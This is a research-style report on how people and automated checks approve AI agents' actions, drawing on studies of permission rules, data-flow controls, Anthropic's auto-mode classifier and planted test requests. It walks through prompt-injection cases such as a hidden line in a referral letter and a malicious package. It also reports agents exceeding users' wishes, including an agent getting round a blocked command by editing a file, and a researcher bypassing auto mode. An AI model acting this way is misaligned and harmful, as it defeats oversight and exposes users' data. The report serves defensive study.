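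After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules also didn't reliably save time, although the savings could grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once.

Besides the 114 "ask" rules, participants wrote 16 "never" rules and 10 "allow" rules. Under the "ask" rules, they reviewed 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. If participants had approved the 199 actions at the 40.3% rate of people without rules, this group would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than the group that reviewed every action. Most of the lost protection therefore came from participants approving actions they were asked about, rather than from "allow" rules.

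The two approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests in it, so those who did answer requests may have been more lenient. But counting all overreach, including actions that never produced a request, 60.4% went ahead under the rules, compared with 40.3% when people had to review every action. The missing requests can explain only a small part of the difference.

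Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved so much. They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, much as warnings reassured some people using compromised agents. They also found it hard to stick to their earlier preferences. When "ask" rules sent them 56 overreach actions that they had previously said an assistant should never take, they approved 24.

A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach and blocking them wouldn't have stopped any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, but they didn't know which actions were coming. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

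The group with the AI model is also a small test of whether people are more careful when a larger share of the requests is harmful. With screening, overreach made up 70% of requests instead of 39%, yet participants blocked slightly less of it than the group without screening. Overreach was common in all three groups, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that people miss rare targets. The study also took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to grow tired of the requests.

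The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, and users might have welcomed some of its extra help. People might be stricter about an injected action such as sending records to a stranger, or they might miss one that looked more routine. Nineteen of the participants with rules joined after random assignment had ended, but the difference from approving every action was still 25 points without them, so they don't account for the result.

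Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs. An employer therefore can't judge a permission system by asking staff whether they feel in control.

### Approvals that people can reuse within limits

People find it hard to give a firm yes or no to a rule covering all outgoing messages. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that works this way.

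ConLeash checks each tool call before it runs. It records where the call gets its information, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and whether the call reads, changes or deletes anything. If all of these fall within limits the user has already approved, the call runs. If not, ConLeash offers the user several permissions, some broader than others. The user can also set prohibitions that later approvals cannot override.

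Suppose an agent needs to search a folder of sales documents for a price. An ordinary "always allow" button would let it use the search tool anywhere from then on, including in the user's private files. With ConLeash, the user can allow searches in the sales folder only, and a search elsewhere triggers a new approval request. The system also tracks sensitive data as it moves between tools, so the agent can't get around a ban on emailing a file by compressing it first.

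On a benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without asking and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 tool calls, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a limit. If each detection produced one request, users would answer about six requests per session, plus any false alarms, instead of about 29 if the agent asked about every call.

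In the user study, 16 people granted limited standing permissions with ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with an ordinary prompt. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. This suggests that people will commit to a rule if it is narrow enough, whereas few of Yan's participants would do so for broad categories. But the group was very small, and choosing narrower permissions doesn't show that people would catch attacks.

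ConLeash still relies on the reviewer when a call crosses a limit that isn't a firm prohibition. If the clinician has allowed letters to practices in the hospital's directory, a letter to the attacker's address will trigger an approval request, but she could approve it and even widen the limit. A letter with a false allergy could go to an approved practice without another request. The researchers also assume that the services supplying the agent's tools aren't malicious, so their results don't cover an attacker who controls one.

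### When to interrupt

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask how the timing of checks can save time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Participants typically checked whether the result was right, looked back through the steps for any mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

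Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time for the whole task. Checking more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo after a mistake.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step takes *s* seconds and goes wrong with probability *e*, and each check takes *c* seconds. If the user checks every *k* steps, the checks add *c*/*k* seconds per step. A mistake will on average mean redoing about half of the steps since the last check, which adds about *e* × *s* × *k*/2 seconds per step. The total is smallest when:

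*k* = √(2*c* / (*e* × *s*))

If steps and checks each take 20 seconds and one step in 20 goes wrong, the user should check about every six steps. If only one step in 1,000 goes wrong, the best interval rises to about 45 steps.

In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the intermediate checks. This is useful evidence for agents that make ordinary mistakes, but the experiment did not measure how often people stopped an attack.

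A model of this kind may put checks in the wrong places under attack, because it makes checks less frequent as the agent becomes more reliable. Zhou and colleagues describe typical long tasks as having about 30 steps, so checking every 45 steps would mean no checks before the end. By then, an agent that had followed an injected instruction might already have sent the records. The calculation treats this as a step to redo, but the clinician can't get the records back by redoing the task.

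It makes more sense to tie a check to an event than to a number of steps. Injected actions become possible once the agent reads the attacker's text, and an attacker who knew the schedule of checks could try to delay the harmful action until just after one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends confirming a step when it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. In the referral case, the agent could read all the letters without interruption and ask only when it was about to send something.

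### Batches, time pressure and repeated interruptions

None of these experiments compared approving agent actions one at a time with approving them in batches, but the Baltimore hospital's software illustrates one danger of batches. When a drug order triggered several alerts of the main types, they appeared in the same window in identical lettering, and one click on "Override" dismissed them all. An order could trigger up to 21 alerts. An "approve all" button would similarly let an injected action through along with harmless ones.

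Batches could still help if the reviewer decided on each action separately. The clinician might review the day's outgoing referrals after her last appointment, when no patient is waiting. Seeing them together could also help her notice an address unlike the others. But this would delay referrals by several hours, so she would need to review urgent ones as they came up.

The evidence on time pressure comes mostly from people's accounts of their own work. Developers told Salerno and colleagues that how closely they supervised agents depended on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several skipped the agent's reasoning because it took too long to read. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. These accounts suggest that deadlines reduce checking, but they don't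 show by how much.

The catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more approval prompts, allow a rough estimate of how much too many prompts could weaken review. If an agent asked about all 100 of its actions, with a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 and 5% for the rest, and injected actions were equally likely at any point, reviewers would catch 11% of them on average. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions and the catch rate stayed at 17%, reviewers would stop more attacks overall as long as those ten included at least 65% of the injected actions. This comparison assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline, which the published results don't establish.

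An employer can also base the number of requests on how much time reviewers have. People typically took 33 seconds per decision with the linked statement of consequences, so ten minutes a day is enough for about 18 requests.

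## Which decisions should software make instead of a person?

Software should make the decisions that people can settle before the agent starts work, such as which addresses may ever receive patient records. Software applies a fixed rule consistently, regardless of what is in an attacker's letter. For cases that nobody wrote a rule for, an automated action check can use a model to judge each action as the agent proposes it. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, such a check blocked many more dangerous commands than people did. But these checks do poorly when the user never said what the agent may touch, or when the harm is in a file that the check doesn't read.

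### Rules about where data may go

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the agent's work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

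Suppose the clinician asks the agent to draft appointments from the day's referral letters. The privileged model writes a program that takes the patient's name and the requested clinic from each letter, opens the record and drafts an appointment. As with the fixed plan described earlier, the malicious letter might supply a wrong name or clinic, but it can't add a step that sends the records anywhere.

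If the clinician also wants a copy of each record sent to the referring practice, the program needs a sending step, and the attacker's address could end up in it. Each record's tag lists its permitted readers, such as hospital staff and the practices in the hospital's directory. The attacker isn't on that list, so the policy denies the call.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who could read all of them may read the result. Two rules use these labels:

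- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data *d* to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), meaning that every recipient is already allowed to read it.

In Microsoft's tests, a call that sent data out had to satisfy at least one of these two rules. Once the agent has opened the malicious letter, sending the record to a stranger satisfies neither. The software can then block the call or ask the clinician, without having to recognise the hidden line as an attack.

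With these policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL stopped nearly all of them, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Both results depend on correct labels. If the hospital labelled every letter as trusted because it came through the official referral system, the trusted-action rule would not stop instructions planted in a letter.

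Data-flow rules also can't check whether a statement is true. The software would label a false allergy as coming from the letter, and the hospital could block values with that label from entering the record, but that would keep out genuine allergies too.

### A model that judges each action

By contrast, Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, but sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services to a classifier. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding whether to allow it.

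The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the material the agent has read so that planted text can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans incoming material and warns the agent if the material looks like an attack.

In the hospital, a check of this kind would receive the clinician's request for appointments and a proposed email with a patient's record attached. She hadn't asked for that email, so the check would probably block it. But if she had told the agent to send the practice whatever it needed, the same email would look reasonable. The check could compare the address with the directory only if the hospital had added its trusted destinations to the settings.

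The table shows how each kind of gate would probably treat five versions of the case.

| Proposed action | Fixed data-flow rules | Automated action check |
|---|---|---|
| Send records to a stranger when the clinician asked only for appointments | Deny | Probably block |
| Send records to a stranger when she asked the agent to send the practice what it needs | Deny | Uncertain |
| Send the right practice psychiatric notes the patient wanted kept private | Deny if the notes have the right label | Probably allow, unless her request mentions the restriction |
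| Send records to a genuine practice that has changed its address | Deny until someone updates the directory | Uncertain |
| Copy a false allergy from the letter into a draft | Treat it like a true one | Probably allow |

### How many approvals fixed rules can save

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Microsoft) proposes two measures of how much an agent can do without human approval. Both assume that a person must approve any consequential action the rules can't clear. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. When *k* is zero, the agent has to finish the task alone without breaking a rule.

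They compared four agents on AgentDojo. The results below are for agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with labels and rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES needed 61% fewer approvals than the agent that asked every time, and completed a similar share of tasks overall. Prudentia, the researchers' new design, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the rules and labels so it can look for a plan that complies. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8.

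On WASP, a set of tests on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and website. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to act on information in untrusted text, unlike an agent that handles referrals.

These results measure how many decisions people still have to make, not how well they make them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop every injected action that reached them, but the experiments on approval prompts give little reason to expect this. The rules may still help reviewers, because the remaining requests are those that untrusted text could have influenced. Injected actions should therefore make up a larger share of what reviewers see, as they did with the hypothetical filter earlier.

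Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. But if the clinician endorsed the malicious letter without noticing the hidden line, the software would treat the attacker's instruction as trusted too, and that single click could authorise every action the letter asked for. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the endorsement screen to future work, but suggest that it show the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change.

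Earlier tests found that such rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the protected agents had to work without approvals, while the unprotected ones could act as though a person had approved everything. They acknowledge that the rules don't prevent ordinary mistakes. For example, an agent that misunderstands the clinician and cancels the wrong appointment may not break any rule about data.

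### Tests of Anthropic's automated check

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

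Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and reports that the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the withheld attacks, which Anthropic hadn't seen. It caught about half of those it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

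Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with a similar check in the coding agent Codex.

This result is weaker evidence about the check than it first appears, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720 attacks. The effect of a check was easier to measure in Codex, where OpenAI's check cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

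The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, and software vulnerable in 4% of scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing 72 of them without a failure.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged in each mode, so the same gap could appear even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including six with serious harm, and the system flagged all six. If it flagged 95 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them would be harmful. If it flagged 250 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they ran longer or contained attempts that the classifier had already blocked, 2.4%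 would be harmful.

The bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it is. To find out, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions, and ideally assign the mode at random.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine software maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Each request has a clear purpose but leaves the target, extent or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change.

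Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent got the same effect by editing a project file, which auto mode allows without a check. Even among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

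A November 2026 retest explains much of the failure. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of three coding agents on the same requests. Claude Code's check missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. A human reviewer who knew that unwritten rule could have applied it, but the software had no access to it.

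The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

| Check | Out-of-scope actions missed: original request | Limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from those above because the checks don't always give the same answer twice. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of mistake, whereas making a check stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. It also changed the agents' behaviour. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

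Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of this information. Codex's check missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with a more capable model and 77 with its usual one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and the software treats a refusal as a block.

Even when the limits are stated, a check can rate an action as unauthorised and still allow it. In one run, Codex's check rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A hospital wouldn't want an action involving a short but private letter to be approved on those grounds.

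Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct, whereas real users will forget some. The out-of-scope actions also came from ordinary requests rather than attacks, so the results don't show how effective stated limits would be against injection.

A claim that only the user could confirm is more useful to an attacker, such as an email saying that a department head approved a refund. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's request but not the email, the reverse of what the text classifiers described earlier see. It can stop an action that the user clearly didn't want, but it can't tell whether the department head really approved the refund.

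Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't solve this either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two models emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply, although the user had asked only for a summary. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of them, and the version trained to resist injection replied to 88.2%.

### When the command hides its effect

A command can also look harmless when the harmful code is in a file it runs. Players of the browser game described earlier often missed this kind of attack, and automated checks that read only the text of commands miss it too. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command for clearing old build files, which also deletes the source code in a project where someone has changed the settings to make it do so.

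A check called Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records what the command changed, read and tried to send, and passes this record to a model that decides whether the effects fit the user's task. If the model rejects the effects, the software restores the workspace.

In 102 tasks where a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, harm occurred in 71.6% of runs with no check, 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Both checks used the same OpenAI model, so the 62.7% isn't the rate for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. Each task also had a safe version with an identical command. Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions without the report of effects and 1.0% with it.

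Caper handles only shell commands, and restoring the workspace can't undo a sent email. Software for the hospital could do something similar by holding each finished message in an outbox and checking its actual recipients and attachments before sending it. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper, and malicious code could do nothing harmful during the trial run and cause damage later.

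### Limiting what the agent can reach

Willison (2026), who wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, described an attack that auto mode might miss. In his example, the instructions for testing a software package include first downloading some files with a second package. This is a normal step, but the second package steals the user's data. Willison would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm.

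Johann Rehberger, introduced earlier as wunderwuzzi, used a similar trick to get past auto mode less than three weeks later. The attack began with a request to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it under the name of a standard component. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

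Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's success rate of 60% to 80% comes from three or four successes in five runs of each version. That is enough to show that the attack works, but not how often. Willison later added that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted on the page. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the result of none in 720, but the user's computer still runs the attacker's code. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed.

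Both Rehberger and Willison recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. This works well for an agent that writes code but is harder for one that sends letters, because a sandbox that permits email also permits harmful email, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. The hospital could instead use one agent to read the letters, with no way to send anything, and separate software to send records only to addresses in the directory.

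### What is left for people

Default settings have moved quickly towards automated checks. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code as a preview in March and to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By early December, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

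*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users restrict what it could reach, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The researchers took this as evidence that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. That argument is weaker now, because four months later one of the largest of those products stopped asking for approval by default. The survey also found that none of the 21 products labelled data as trusted or untrusted, so fixed data-flow rules had yet to reach ordinary users.

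Their other arguments don't depend on what companies choose. A model that guards another model may be vulnerable to the same attack, and no model can work out a preference the user never expressed. Wang and colleagues therefore want people to state limits directly, such as allowing an agent to read only one folder. Software can enforce such a rule exactly, and the experiment with stated limits suggests that model-based checks benefit too. But it is hard to get people to write good rules. Most of Yan's participants chose "ask" when they could have chosen "never", and Wang and colleagues cite a system for generating rules automatically that produced only 71% of the necessary ones.

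Another position is that people should decide only the cases software can't settle. Kolluri and colleagues' agents ask when an action doesn't comply with the rules, and Yang and colleagues recommend asking the user when the limits are unclear. This keeps requests rare but gives people the hardest decisions. When a practice's address isn't in the directory, the clinician has to find out whether the practice has moved or an attacker wrote the letter. If she has time, she can check by phoning the number already on file.

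Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, although it found that testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. An engineer who reviews two changes a week to a system she runs is in a much better position to spot a dangerous one than a tester answering dozens of prompts about someone else's code. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully.

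An organisation can use both an automated check and a human reviewer. In Claude Code, a user can make certain tools always require approval, even in auto mode, and can forbid others in every mode. Anthropic also designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending private data to outsiders. A user who wants to send it must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

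The hospital could set up its agent in a similar way. Software would refuse to send records to any address outside the directory, and the agent would draft appointments without asking for approval. The clinician would approve the few letters that contained sensitive notes. A colleague who hadn't read the referral letter would confirm each new address by telephone before adding it to the directory.

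## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still reviewing?

An organisation can learn the most by planting test requests among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers refuse. The test requests should be ones that reviewers ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, but AI companies have published no comparable test of their own staff. An approval log is much easier to collect, but it records only who clicked what and when, not whether they examined the request.

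Suppose two reviewers each answer the same 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful, and each refuses 30. Both approve 97%, the same share as Claude Code's users. The first reads every request and might refuse the harmful one along with 29 that contain ordinary mistakes. The second picks 30 to refuse at random, and so has only a 3% chance of stopping the harmful one.

### What other measures can reveal

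| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request | Slow approvals by someone who was distracted |
| Evidence opened | Whether the reviewer looked at the letter or attachment | Whether she understood it |
| Catch rate on planted cases | The share of known harmful requests that reviewers stop | Performance against attacks unlike the planted ones |
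| False denials | Whether a high catch rate comes from refusing too much | Harmful approvals |
| Audits of past approvals | Real harmful actions that got through | Harm that left no trace in the records |

Most adults take about 15 seconds to read a 60-word request, so a reviewer who approves one in two seconds has skimmed it or thinks she recognises it. Longer decisions aren't necessarily better. When Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, people who saw the full log took the longest but approved more harmful requests than people who saw the linked statement of consequences.

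People can also open the evidence and check the wrong thing, so a review that looks diligent in an activity log could still miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded the actions, gaze and physiological signals of 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would expose the fault, or misread that evidence when they had it.

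A reviewer's catch rate means little without the rate of false denials, because a reviewer can catch every harmful request by refusing everything. Hossain and colleagues count an approval screen as a failure if it works by encouraging blanket rejection. To measure false denials, someone has to check a sample of refused requests against what the user wanted.

Audits can expose faults that a glance at the result misses. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent in a biology laboratory that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group only when they went through its steps.

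Such audits take a lot of work. In another of Passi and Singh's examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Random audits will also usually miss rare attacks. In the earlier example of 25,000 requests a year, reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate approved about 22 injected actions. An auditor who checked 500 requests at random would have a 65% chance of finding none of them. The auditor would do better to check every approval that sent data to a new recipient, and to compare each one with the original letter rather than the agent's summary.

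Where people review an agent's actions after it has taken them, an organisation also needs to know how quickly they respond. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring the time from an agent's action to an adequate remedy. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends measuring reviewers' workload and how well the organisation recovers.

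### How airports plant false weapons

Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses the alarm, the system immediately reveals whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger also describe a message that tells screeners when they have missed a planted item.

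Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. It rises with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

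*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the factor by which the number of tests grows. At the airport, a screener needed an average of 125 planted images in six months to reach a reliability of 0.7. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but testing experts recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images.

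Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to find real prohibited items, which the airport had people carry through security in covert tests. Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 of these tests with the screeners' scores. The screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones, so an organisation shouldn't treat its score on planted cases as its catch rate for attacks.

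Some planted images are too easy because they look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners can also learn to recognise the images. Their scores rose over the four years, but the airport had to replace only some of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at detection or more familiar with the images.

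A screener who learns from the feedback that an alarm wasn't a planted item may also assume that the bag is safe, particularly if every threat she has seen was a test. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests alongside the planted images. Their study had no group of screeners working without planted images, so it can't show how much the images improve detection.

### Planting test cases among an agent's requests

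At the hospital, the approval software could occasionally ask the clinician to approve sending a fictional patient's record to an address that looks external but that the hospital controls. If she approved, the software would send nothing and immediately show her what she had missed. If she refused, it would tell her that the request was a test and return her to her work.

Planting the instruction in a letter would test the agent and the clinician together, but a well-defended agent would nearly always ignore it, so the clinician would seldom see a request. Inserting the request directly into the approval queue guarantees that she sees it, but the agent's summary and draft won't contain the supporting falsehoods that a real attack might produce. A hospital could use direct insertion for routine measurement and occasionally stage a full attack in a copy of its system.

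Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies run a similar test by planting flaws, such as a malicious code change, throughout their agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that its monitors flag each week. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The experiment in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands used hired testers rather than the company's own reviewers.

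Assessing each reviewer takes many tests, which is a practical obstacle when there are few real requests. Suppose five clinicians share 25,000 requests a year and the hospital adds 2% more as tests. Each clinician would see 100 tests, nearly enough for a first indication of who needs help if clinicians differ about as much as screeners do. With the automated filter described earlier, however, the five would share only about 272 real requests a year, so giving each of them 100 tests would make the tests outnumber the real requests.

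The hospital could instead measure the clinicians as a group. If it planted 50 tests a year and they caught 35, it could estimate their catch rate at about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. That estimate is accurate enough to tell a working safeguard from one that stops 13.6% of dangerous requests, but not to rank individual clinicians.

Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert by making suspicious requests more common. In the suspicion-score model, with average scores two points apart, raising the share of harmful-looking requests from one in 1,000 to about one in 48 raises the catch rate from under 1% to about 18%. This is a good reason to keep running the tests, but it also means the hospital can learn little about a team that never gets tests from the score of a team that expects them.

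Several things could go wrong:

- **The test escapes.** A fictional patient or false allergy could end up in a real record, so the software has to keep test data separate and block the action whatever the reviewer decides.
- **Reviewers learn the signs.** If every test involves an unfamiliar address, they may stop looking at attachments. The hospital needs to vary the tests and retire those that everyone catches.
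- **A real attack looks like a test.** A clinician who thinks she has spotted another exercise may refuse the request without reporting it. She should have to report both in the same way.
- **Reviewers refuse too much.** Planting unusual but legitimate requests as well would reveal this. Some airport systems can similarly insert whole images of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

### What training achieves

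Organisations have tested phishing training on a much larger scale than any training for people who supervise agents. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, which sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months. Employees in four groups saw training material if they clicked the link, while those in a control group saw an error page.

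On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation that switched from the second message to the first could report a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. Planted approval requests would give similarly misleading results if their difficulty changed from month to month.

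The effect was small partly because only people who clicked received training, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken their compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

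Other field studies also found little benefit from phishing training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that training people when they clicked was ineffective and could have harmful side effects. Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study in which training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. The benefit may have come mainly from reminding people that phishing exists.

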